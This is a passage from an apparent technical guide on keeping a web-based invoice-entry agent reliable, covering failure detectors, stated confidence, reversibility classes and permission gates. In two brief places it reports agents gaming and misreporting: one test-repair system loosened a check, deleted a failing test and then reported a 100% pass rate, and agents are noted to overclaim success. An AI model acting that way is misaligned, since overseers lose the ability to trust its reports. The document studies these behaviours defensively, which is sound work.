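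The operator should also keep a list of known error codes that states whether the program should wait, retry, correct the request or stop after each one. The most important entry is the default for codes not on the list. Unless the program was only reading a page, that default should be to hold the invoice and alert someone, because a retry could create a second invoice, as it could after the timeout on Submit. Retrying can still help where it is safe, since many errors are temporary. In the tests in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), retrying after timeouts raised the weakest agent's success from as little as 30% to 100%.

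The same default should apply to unfamiliar messages that do not look like errors. If the portal normally returns "Invoice received" but instead returns "Request queued for review", the program should treat the invoice as unresolved.

A list of error codes can't catch a plausible wrong answer from a tool. Mazumder and Lia also gave agents out-of-date data, and the weakest agent succeeded in only three or four of ten cases, whichever remedy was tried. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites a similar finding by Kraishan that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The comparison with a separate record is needed to catch these failures.

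### Limits on repetition, time and spending

A limit stops a run that is making no progress, whatever the cause. The simplest limit counts identical actions that leave the page unchanged. It should not be too low, since the agents in StressWeb repeated an action in most runs even on unaltered sites. *SHERLOC* (2026), a system that locates faults in program code, warns its agent about repeated unproductive calls and, at the step limit, makes it answer from what it has found so far. That is reasonable when the answer is a list of suspicious files, but an invoice agent at its limit should report the invoice as unfinished, because a forced answer could easily become a silent failure.

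Limits on running time and model spending protect the budget. Limits on the agent's actions matter more for the company's accounts: one Submit per invoice, a maximum amount per invoice and a maximum number of invoices per hour. The Submit limit stops the agent from blindly submitting again after the timeout. The maximum amount may stop an invoice for 125,000 euros, but stopping one for 1.25 euros would require a minimum amount. Neither limit helps with the new Save button if the program counts only clicks on Submit.

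| Check | Amount 1.250,00 | Timeout after Submit | Save that also submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fields and labels | Misses | Misses | Catches only if the form also looks different |
| Schema | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Purchase order | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Portal's records after the action | Catches if the expected amount comes from the order | Shows that the outcome is uncertain | Catches after one invoice |
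| One Submit per invoice | Misses | Prevents a second attempt | Misses |

### Replaying a procedure and calling for help

If a job is always the same, the agent can follow a stored procedure and use the checks to decide when to depart from it. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2025) built such procedures automatically. The agent first attempted each task and up to three variations of it, five times each. A model turned the failed attempts into preconditions and postconditions, and the successful ones into recovery instructions. During later runs, GPT-4o checked each condition against a screenshot. If a condition did not hold, the agent retried the step up to three times using the recovery instructions. If the retries failed, it told the user where and why it had failed.

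On fifteen groups of tasks, agents succeeded 24.2% of the time without a procedure, 48.6% with an ordinary plan that had no checks, and 70.1% with ReUseIt's checks and recovery instructions. When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery instructions but kept the checks, success fell to 50.1%, because agents tended to repeat their first mistake. So most of the gain over an ordinary plan came from telling the agent what to do after a failed check. These scores are approximate because GPT-4o also judged success, and a person who reviewed 45 of its judgments found about 78% of them correct.

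All fifteen tasks only involved looking up information, so three retries could do no harm. The invoice agent's operator would have to exclude Submit from the retries, and Save as well once it is unclear what that button does. The learning stage would need a copy of the portal, because the method depends on failed attempts.

The explanations made people's work easier. In a first study, six participants needed about 15 minutes each to find what had gone wrong in recordings of three failed tasks. In a later study, seven of nine participants found that ReUseIt's messages helped them understand the agent's problems.

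A model can also repair the procedure itself. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran 120 tests based on recordings from 2023, each for a different live website. By late 2024 all of them failed. The researchers repaired every test by hand, and about six months later 98 had broken again. OpenAI's o3 model, given the error, the code and a labelled screenshot, then repaired 81 of those. The researchers had chosen the longest test for each site, so shorter procedures may last longer. They counted a repair as successful if one of up to five suggestions got the test past the step where it had failed, so the repaired step may not have done what its author intended.

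The agent should not have permission to change the checks. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a system that could edit its own tests. In one case the system replaced a requirement that a value equal 5 with one that almost any value would satisfy. In another it deleted a test it could not repair, then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. An invoice agent with the same freedom might clear a mismatch between an invoice and its purchase order by loosening the comparison, so a person should approve any such edit.

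### Routine test tasks

These checks all run while the agent is handling real invoices, but a routine test can find a change earlier. Each morning, before the real work starts, the agent enters a test invoice from a fictitious supplier, for which the operator already knows the correct result. The program then checks the draft, the amount and the number of submitted invoices. If the Save button now submits invoices instead of saving drafts, only the test invoice is sent by mistake, and the accounts department must be able to recognise and discard it.

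*Rehearsed Multi-Agent Live Product Demonstrations with Real-Time Voice Question Answering* (2026) describes a similar rehearsal. Before the demonstration, a program performs every scripted action in a real browser, and a model repairs the locators that fail, in up to three rounds. The system accepts a script once 70% of the actions work and only narrates the others. An invoice procedure needs every step, so a single failure in the rehearsal should keep the agent from starting.

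A test invoice in the English format will never reveal a problem with German amounts, so every incident should add a case to the test set. *Chronicle* (2026) offers a way to do this when an agent's behaviour is hard to reproduce. It records a failed run, then replays most of it from the record while running only the part that the developer has changed. On six recorded failures, full replay gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. Replay tests can check a fix to the agent, but they cannot reveal that the live portal has changed, because the other responses come from the record. The operator therefore also needs tests that run against the live portal.

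If the agent runs the live test after every 20 invoices, a change that the test can detect will affect at most 20 real ones. On portals that do not allow fictitious invoices, the agent can still open the form, compare its fields with the stored version and leave without saving. This check will reveal the new tabs but not the button's new function.

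## Using the model's internal signals to recognise unfamiliar input

A statistical detector summarises what ordinary inputs look like and flags any input that differs too much, so, unlike a rule, it might catch a change that nobody foresaw. Many detectors use the model's internal signals. As a language model processes a screenshot and an instruction, each layer represents them as a long list of numbers, known as an embedding or hidden state, and similar inputs tend to produce similar numbers. To read these numbers, a company has to run a model whose weights are public. A company that rents a commercial model usually gets only its output, so it has to rely on cruder signals such as the model's stated confidence.

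### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and the program raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more familiar ones. The ROC curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds, and the area under the curve, or AUROC, summarises it in one number. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose three familiar pages score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar page scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

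An operator has to pick one threshold, though, so a second measure is often more informative. The tester sets the threshold so that the program accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then counts the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. These are the ones the detector misses. Guessing misses 95% of them. (Research papers label this measure FPR95.)

### GEM and its distance bands

*GEM* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first tested five older detectors on data from phones, computers and web browsers. One used output entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over several possible answers. The best of the five measured how far an input's embedding was from the average embedding of familiar inputs.

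| | Phones | Computers | Web browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entropy: AUROC | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Output entropy: unfamiliar inputs missed | 93% | 86% | 87% |
| Best older method: AUROC | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best older method: unfamiliar inputs missed | 49% | 46% | 32% |

Output entropy did little better than guessing at recognising unfamiliar input on computers and browsers. An agent usually outputs a short command, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the model's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar screens were hard to tell apart. For the distance method, the researchers used whichever layer of the model best separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Finding that layer requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which an operator would not have.

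GEM refines the distance method in four steps:

1. Run the model on its training data and record an embedding $e_i$ for each pair of screenshot and instruction.
2. Average the embeddings to get the centroid $c$, and compute each distance $d_i = \lVert e_i - c \rVert$.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the distances. This describes them as a sum of bell curves, $p(d) = \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(d \mid m_j, s_j^2)$, where curve $j$ has weight $\pi_j$, centre $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$. A standard criterion that penalises extra curves determines how many to use.
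4. Accept a new input if its distance lies within three standard deviations of any centre. Otherwise, stop the agent and alert the user.

Suppose the curves have centres at 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. The accepted bands are then 7 to 13 and 17 to 23. GEM flags a page at distance 15 because it falls between the bands. It also flags a page at distance 4, although that page is closer to the average than any page it accepts. If the redesigned invoice portal is at distance 11, GEM accepts it.

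A new form can pass even if its embedding is very different from the old form's, because the check uses only the distance from the centroid. In two dimensions, with the centroid at the origin, the old form might be at (11, 0) and the new one at (−11, 0). They are 22 apart, but both are 11 from the centroid. Wider bands also let more pages through. At five standard deviations, the two bands in the example would meet at 15, and the page there would pass too.

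### What GEM's tests measured

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, on AITZ, a collection of tasks from more than 70 Android apps. They counted test screens from AITZ as familiar and eight other datasets as unfamiliar. For five of the eight, GEM correctly classified every input as familiar or unfamiliar. On average, it was 23.7 percentage points more accurate than the best older method on each dataset, and it added 0.05 seconds to a step that took 0.77 seconds.

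GEM's published precision and accuracy imply that it failed to flag about 45% of the unfamiliar screens in each of the two desktop datasets. Its accuracy was still high, at 89.5% and 96.9%, because familiar screens greatly outnumbered unfamiliar ones in both tests and GEM accepted all of the familiar ones.

GEM also failed with some models. On phones, its accuracy was 94% to nearly 100% with UI-TARS and four Qwen models, but 33% with two versions of OS-Atlas, a model built for operating screens, and 29% with LLaVA-1.5, an older general model. On computers, accuracy with LLaVA-1.5 was 72%, but about that share of the test screens were familiar, so the detector was accepting almost every screen.

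Wu and colleagues point out that OS-Atlas had already been trained on most of the phone datasets. If so, those screens were not really unfamiliar to the model, and GEM was arguably correct to accept them. But when used with OS-Atlas, GEM also accepted most of the unfamiliar computer and web screens, which this doesn't explain. An operator who changes models would have to fit and test the detector again.

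The bigger problem for detecting a redesign is that these tests compare whole datasets. Datasets can differ in device, screen size, language and the wording of instructions at once, and a detector can separate them by any of these. A redesigned invoice form keeps the same supplier names and instruction, and probably the same company logo. Perfect separation of Android screens from web pages is therefore weak evidence that GEM would notice two new tabs, and no part of the study compares a website before and after a redesign.

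No detector of this kind can catch a change that leaves its input the same. If the new Save button looks exactly like the old one, the screenshot and instruction before the click are the same as last week, so the embedding and the distance are the same too. The German amount does change the screenshot, but only by swapping a point and a comma, which may barely change the embedding of a whole page. GEM is more likely to flag the timeout message, but only after the agent has pressed Submit.

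### Unfamiliar pages and likely failures

Even a perfect novelty detector would not identify which invoices an agent will process incorrectly. The models in Gómez and Sánchez's study had little trouble with unfamiliar invoice templates, so stopping at each one would have interrupted a lot of correct work. Agents also often fail on pages they have visited many times.

GEM's data show that, within the AITZ dataset, the agent tended to choose the right action more often on inputs farther from the centroid, with a slight dip at middle distances. Wu and colleagues suggest that such inputs are easier to tell apart from others, so the model learns them better. A rule that treated distant inputs as risky would therefore have flagged some of the inputs the agent handled best.

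*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about classifiers. A model trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, because training did not require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs. Its uncertainty is about which label to choose, and its embeddings reflect the features that helped it choose, so neither necessarily shows that a picture is unlike the training data. In the paper's tests on ImageNet, a large image collection, methods based on the model's confidence missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

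An unfamiliar input may still have the same correct answer, as when a photograph is turned into a cartoon, or it may belong to a new class for which the model has no correct answer. A moved field on the invoice form is like the cartoon, while the new Save button is closer to a new class. Training a model to be uncertain about unusual inputs can make it less accurate when the correct answer hasn't changed. One image classifier trained this way lost more than ten points of accuracy on altered pictures that kept their original labels.

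### LEASH and the distance to past failures

An operator who mainly wants to know whether the agent will fail can use a detector that compares the current input with past successes and failures. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to decide when a weak, cheap agent should pass its task to a strong, expensive one. The weak agent is a small open model, and the strong agent is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Another copy of Opus 5, the manager, divides each task into subgoals and checks screenshots to see whether the agent has met them.

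The researchers first let the weak agent attempt 99 reference tasks without help. They recorded its hidden state after it had read each task and again after every action, and labelled these states as successes or failures. The label for an action came from the manager's verdict on the subgoal where there was one, and otherwise from the final result. For a new hidden state $h$, the score is

$$u(h) = d^2_{\text{success}}(h) - d^2_{\text{failure}}(h),$$

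where each $d$ is the distance to the average of one group. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot anyway. If the squared distance is 9 to the successes and 4 to the failures, the score is 5, which suggests trouble.

The LEASH score can't reliably detect unfamiliar pages. A page unlike anything in the reference tasks might have a squared distance of 410 from the successes and 415 from the failures, which gives a reassuring score of −5. The formula uses the same weights for both groups, so whatever makes a page equally far from both cancels out, leaving only its position along the line from successes to failures. An operator who can read hidden states could also calculate a plain distance, and distrust the LEASH score when that distance is unusually large.

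The thresholds follow from how many tasks the operator is willing to escalate. Let $p_0$ be the share escalated at the start and $p$ the share escalated overall. The share of the remaining tasks to escalate during the run is then

$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

If 20 of 100 tasks go to the strong agent at the start and 50 go to it overall, then 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%, go to it later. Wang and colleagues aimed for 25% at the start and 50% overall, so one third of the remaining tasks would go to it later.

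The first threshold is the score that 20% of the reference tasks exceed. The program sets the second using the highest single-step score from each remaining reference task, because one step above the threshold is enough to hand over the task. A threshold that 5% of individual steps exceed would escalate far too many tasks. If the steps were independent, 64% of 20-step tasks would cross it at least once.

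These thresholds are set to send a target share of tasks to the strong agent, and they do not estimate how likely failure is. The target in the tests was 50%, and the actual share ranged from 43% to 64%. Whether a given risk justifies asking for help is a separate decision.

### Results on OSWorld

Wang and colleagues tested LEASH on 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, with at most 50 actions per task. For comparison, they sent about the same share of tasks to Opus 5 at random.

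| Weak agent | Tasks escalated | Success alone | Random escalation | LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 45% | 42.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64% | 37.4% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 (30B-A3B) | 43% | 45.0% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 51.9% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

Opus 5 working alone succeeded on 72.9% of tasks and cost $0.51 per task, compared with $0.35 to $0.41 for LEASH. Only the Qwen3.5 version of LEASH matched Opus 5, with 193 successes against 191. The other three LEASH versions fell short by three to seven percentage points. Opus 5 had no manager in this comparison, so some of LEASH's success may come from better planning.

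Any detector that passes work to a better model will raise the success rate, so its gain needs to be compared with the gain from passing on inputs chosen at random. GEM raised the accuracy of single actions from 49.4% to 58.8% by sending flagged inputs to GPT-4o, but Wu and colleagues did not test how much sending randomly chosen inputs would have raised it.

LEASH's gains are large considering how weak its signal is. For the two models with published comparisons, the signal's AUROC was 0.60 and 0.75 at the start of a task and 0.58 and 0.61 during it. A signal this weak can be enough to divide work between two models, since a needless escalation only costs some money, but it would be a poor basis for an alarm that stops the invoice agent and calls a person.

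After the handover, the weak model still runs at the strong agent's first step and every third step after that. It reads the history and proposes an action, which the program never carries out. If the resulting hidden state scores higher than 90% of the reference steps, the program discards the strong agent's pending action and asks it to reconsider with more effort, without showing it the weak model's proposal. This timing suits the invoice agent, because the program can discard a pending Submit before anything reaches the portal.

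With Qwen3.5, the agents succeeded on 73.7% of tasks with this check and 67.9% without it, a difference of 15 tasks. It is unclear how much of that gain is due to the check. On the 31 tasks where it intervened, the agents succeeded about 20 times, compared with 15 without it. But they also succeeded about seven more times on escalated tasks where it never intervened, which looks like ordinary variation between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the check's effect.

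A company could build a similar reference bank for its invoice agent, but an agent that has entered hundreds of invoices correctly would supply few examples of failure. Silent failures would also be labelled as successes unless the labels came from the portal's records and the purchase orders. When the operator tests the detector, all steps from one run must be in either the fitting data or the test data. When Wang and colleagues let steps from the same task appear in both, the AUROC rose to a meaningless 0.997.

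### Stated confidence and behaviour

An operator who rents a model can still ask it how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models state their confidence at every step of long web research tasks. Confidence stated at the end of a run predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on the probabilities of the model's words. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first did little to predict whether the final answer was correct.

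The researchers therefore recommend waiting for the final answer and restarting if confidence is low. This is fine for research, but by then the invoice agent has already pressed Submit. Its operator could ask for a confidence score once the draft is complete and hold back Submit until the score arrives, although nobody has shown that the score is as reliable for a finished draft as for a final answer.

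*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In the agent runs it analyses, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Analysing all steps together also hid overconfidence late in the runs. An invoice agent would be about to submit at that point, and agents already tend to claim more successes than they achieve.

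The value of stated confidence also depends heavily on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting whether a single click would miss its target. On one dataset, asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.97 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.56 with GPT-5.4 and 0.52 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may differ. Methods that read hidden states were the most dependable on open models, but a method's rank on open models barely predicted its rank on commercial ones (the average correlation was 0.08).

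An agent's behaviour can predict failure better than its confidence does. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-use agents that failed in different ways. One, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, got stuck in loops, and returning to earlier states predicted its failures with an AUROC of 0.77. The other's runs looked clean but it misreported the result, and the best predictor was the amount of text it generated, with an AUROC of 0.80. In both cases, such signals predicted failure better than the agent's own report. A program can count repeated states and words of output without access to the model's hidden states, but a threshold that suits one agent may not suit another.

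Hidden states can also give an earlier warning than stated confidence, at least on some tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained small classifiers (probes) to predict failure from hidden states. The probe for one model on a simulated shop improved from an AUROC of 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, while another model's probe was close to guessing at first. However, a probe may partly be recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. An invoice operator needs this comparison because the invoice agent does the same task all day.

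### Predicting the next screen

The new Save button defeats any detector that looks only at the page before the click. A detector might still catch it by comparing what happens next with what should have happened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, built a model called LGWM for this purpose. From the current screen and the action, it predicts the embedding of the next screen. The score is

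$$1 - \cos(\hat z, z),$$

where $\hat z$ is the predicted embedding and $z$ the observed one. The score is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

LGWM was trained on 1.85 million recorded steps and tested on 222 pairs of cases. In each pair, the same login screen appeared once after an action that should lead to it and once after an unrelated action, such as tapping "View order". A detector that uses only the resulting screen must give both cases the same score, so its AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. LGWM reached 0.987 and took 17 milliseconds per decision.

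This could help with the Save button: if the portal shows "Invoice submitted" after the agent presses Save, the result does not match the action. But the test used login screens from unrelated recordings, which are much easier to distinguish from the expected page than "submitted" is from "saved". If the portal still says "Saved", there may be nothing to detect. Counting submitted invoices would catch the same mistake just as early and more directly.

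A harmless new layout can also differ from what LGWM predicts. The size of the mismatch did not help distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones (AUROC 0.513). A simple classifier that used the direction of the mismatch reached 0.953, but it needed labelled examples of both kinds. For a rented model, prompting is easier. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.995 on the main test when it was given both screens and the action and asked whether they were consistent.

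None of GEM, LEASH and LGWM was tested on the same website before and after a redesign. Kumar and colleagues come closer. They keep the model fixed, change the dataset, and find that the same methods tend to do well. But when a detector needs fitting, they fit it on part of each new dataset, and an operator has no such data when a site has just been redesigned.

A company with copies of both versions of its portal could run the missing test. It would fit the detector on the old version, enter the same invoices in both, and calculate one AUROC for telling new pages from old and another for telling failed invoices from successful ones on the new version. If the first is 0.95 and the second 0.55, the detector can detect that the portal has changed, but it barely helps in choosing which invoices a person should check.

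## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Counting submitted invoices after each Save catches the redesigned button, but only once an unchecked invoice has reached the accounts department. Many mistakes surface much later, such as when a supplier complains about an underpayment after a month. By then the company can still delete a wrong draft, but it can't recall an email that the supplier has read. An operator should therefore sort the agent's actions before the first run and put the strictest checks before those that can't be undone.

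Zhai and colleagues argue that an operator has to change the tools or the order of the work to make an action easier to reverse. For instance, the portal's owner could add a cancel function. The agent could also save all the day's drafts before submitting any, which leaves time to check the whole batch while any mistakes are still in drafts.

### Five classes and a strict default

*Can You Undo It?* proposes five standard Reversibility Classes and software that looks up the class of each action an agent requests.

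| Class | What is possible afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact return to the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
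| R4, irreversible | Neither restoration nor compensation | Never act without explicit approval |

An action belongs in R1 only if the program has a full record of the earlier state, the agent's own account is allowed to restore that state without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an audit log holds a supplier's old bank details, a change to those details meets the first requirement but may meet neither of the others.

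If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A tool missing from the register gets R4, unless it carries labels from a source the operator trusts. The operator can write rules that lower the class for particular requests, but each rule should describe a form known to be safe. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes.

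The classes describe only what happens if an action succeeds as requested. A timeout after Submit therefore doesn't make Submit easier to undo, and the operator has to plan for the possibility that the submission went through.

### The invoice agent's actions

The invoice agent's actions fall roughly into the following classes. The agent does not yet pay or email anyone, but a company might well add these actions.

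| Action | Class | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read a PDF or a list | R0 | Reading changes nothing |
| Save a new draft | R1 | The agent can delete the draft, and nobody outside has seen it |
| Edit an existing record | R1 | Only if the program stored the old values first; otherwise up to R4 |
| Submit | R2 or R3 | R2 if the agent can withdraw the invoice at a known cost; R3 if it must ask the accounts department |
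| Pay | R3 or R4 | The supplier would have to return an overpayment, and might not |
| Email a supplier | R4 | The supplier cannot unread the message |

If a company pays 1.25 euros instead of 1,250, it can easily correct the error by paying the rest, but a payment of 125,000 is not easy to correct. The operator can't know in advance whether an error will make a payment too small or too large, so the stricter class should apply.

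Other schemes classify some of these actions differently. Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) has only two classes and calls an action irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Email is irreversible under this definition, and Submit probably is too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by their consequences as well as their reversibility, with one class for filings that have legal effect. Two classes may be enough to decide where the invoice agent should pause, but the company needs finer classes to decide which mistakes it can cover from a budget.

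Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actions that change nothing or have an exact inverse}}{\text{all actions available for the task}}.$$

This invoice agent can read, save, edit and submit, so its ratio $\rho$ is 3/4. The researchers infer that at least a share $1-\rho$ of an agent's steps will be costly or impossible to reverse, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. By that reasoning, a 20-step invoice run would have at least five such steps, but it has only one.

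### How reliable the classes are

*Can You Undo It?* classified 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. It put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 115 in R4 (irreversible), and 88 in the three classes in between. By this count, 57% of the tools that change anything are irreversible.

The protocol lets developers label their own tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, but these labels don't reliably replace the sorting. The researchers found labels for 481 of the tools and translated them into classes, and 118 of the results differed from their own classification. One reason is that no label expresses compensation, so the translation never produces R2. More worryingly, ten tools that the researchers put in R4 were labelled read-only.

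The two researchers' own classes are drafts written with AI assistance, so a mismatch does not show which side is wrong. One of the researchers later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of those ratings matched the register, and 67 of the others were stricter.

| Class in the register | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
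| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The sample overstates the disagreement because it deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its size in the register gives about 74% agreement. But the reviewer judged 30 of the 31 supposedly restorable R1 actions harder to undo. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. An operator can probably classify reading and emailing correctly from a description, but should test on the actual portal whether the agent can restore a draft or a record.

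### Undo commands that erase a colleague's work

The researchers ran such tests on files, two common programs and web forms. In the file tests, a program saved a copy of a text file and then edited the original. In some cases it also simulated a later edit by a colleague. The researchers compared three ways of undoing the first edit, each on four files. One was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's change.

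| Method | No later edit | Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the colleague's edit | Erases the colleague's edit |
| Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Works | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Leaves the file alone |

The same problem arose with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code. The tested command for undoing the latest version worked if the agent had recorded that version. If a colleague had recorded another version since, the command removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. It also failed to restore everything if the agent's version completed a merge, because Git's record of the unfinished merge was gone.

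In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table also erased the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a test that compared only those two states would have recorded a success.

A safer way to change an existing row was to store the old value and restore it only if the row still held the agent's value. This suits edits in the invoice portal. If the agent changes an amount from 900 to 1,250 and a colleague then corrects it to 1,200, the program should leave the 1,200 and alert someone.

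Text in an open form is easier to lose than a saved draft. The researchers typed text into test pages in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Loading the address again recovered all the text only if the page had been saving every change on the computer. Reopening the closed tab recovered text in ordinary text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved rich-text editors came back empty in all three. Web portals usually store drafts on a server, which these tests did not cover.

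The researchers chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often an operator could undo a real action. They did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change during the rollback. Their software only classifies actions, so the company still has to provide backups, undo commands and protection for later work.

### How often a permission gate interrupts

A permission gate holds some of the agent's actions until a person or program approves them. The software in *Can You Undo It?* requests approval before R2, R3 and R4 actions by default. To estimate how often it would interrupt work, the researchers applied it to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary office and customer-service tasks. It would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A much cruder rule that requires approval for everything except reading would have led to 1,895 requests.

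The five classes saved no interruptions here. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A real refusal might also have changed what the agent did next. The researchers acknowledge that they have not measured whether the gate prevents harm in practice.

Requiring approval before each Submit would interrupt someone for every invoice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends batching low-risk actions, pausing before the first consequential one and showing the person exactly what it will do. If the agent saves its drafts first, a person could approve twenty submissions from one list that shows the supplier, amount and purchase order for each.

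Some approvals do not need a person. In *MemTX* (2026), the gate blocks an irreversible action while the belief behind it is provisional. A refund, for example, has to wait until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible. The invoice program could likewise block Submit until the amount matches the purchase order.

### Searching for an inverse

Instead of looking up a fixed class, a program can search for a way back before each action. In the system that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe, a person first lists which tools reverse or offset which others. The program then looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed ones, and scores each step of that sequence:

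- An exact inverse scores $w$, the person's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition currently holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensating action scores $w(1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ represents what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible action or an effect on outsiders scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence is the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program refuses the action if that score is below 0.80. If withdrawing an invoice has $w = 0.9$ and $\ell = 0.2$, its score is 0.72, so the agent may not submit the invoice.

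Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores, which run from 0 to 1, improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on the airline tasks, but the strongest airline model fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and one model fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. In retail, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are legitimate customer requests. An invoice agent with this gate might be unable to submit anything, so asking for approval makes more sense than refusing.

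It is also unclear whether the search helped. When Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, the program refused almost every change, because the airline list contained none. That version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A rule that refused nearly every change would apparently have done as well, and task scores do not measure how much harm either version prevented.

### Setting a budget for recovery

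Even if a way back exists, it may be too expensive. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore examine whether an agent can reverse an action within a budget. An action may have several possible outcomes $s'$, and a recovery plan may play out in several ways $\rho$ from each of them. For a given plan, they define two costs:

$$\text{weak} = \max_{s'} \min_{\rho} \text{cost}(\rho), \qquad \text{strong} = \max_{s'} \max_{\rho} \text{cost}(\rho).$$

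The weak cost measures the best possible recovery from the worst outcome, while the strong cost measures the worst possible recovery and applies only to plans that always succeed in the end.

In their example, a shopping agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of one unit, even in the worst case. Undoing an order that has shipped takes ten units for the return and two more to find the item again and put it back in the cart, so the weak cost is 12. But the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it again, so the strong cost has no upper limit.

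Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. They found a possible recovery for 900 actions, but a limit on the worst-case cost of recovery for only 383. The method left 813 unclassified. It also needs a complete model of what each action can do, which a company using someone else's portal does not have. The distinction between possible recovery and recovery with a limited cost is still useful for R2. If a company approves a budget for reversing submitted invoices, it should base the budget on the worst case. If it cannot limit the worst-case cost, it should require approval for each invoice.

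### When a known button changes

All of these methods depend on a correct record of what each action does, and a redesign can make that record wrong. Agents that operate a screen are especially vulnerable to this because they make nearly every change by clicking and typing, and a click can be R0 or R4 depending on the button. If the register lists Save on the invoice form as R1 but the redesigned Save button sends the invoice, the gate will let the agent press it and the invoice will go out without approval. The redesign has lowered the agent's reversibility ratio from 3/4 to 1/2, but the register still shows 3/4.

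The strict default for unknown tools can help if the operator stores the form's version with each button's class, as with skills. When the form no longer matches the stored version, its buttons count as unknown and are classed as R4 until someone has tested them. Like the precondition checks, this misses a change in what a button does if the form itself stays the same, so the operator still needs the routine test invoice.

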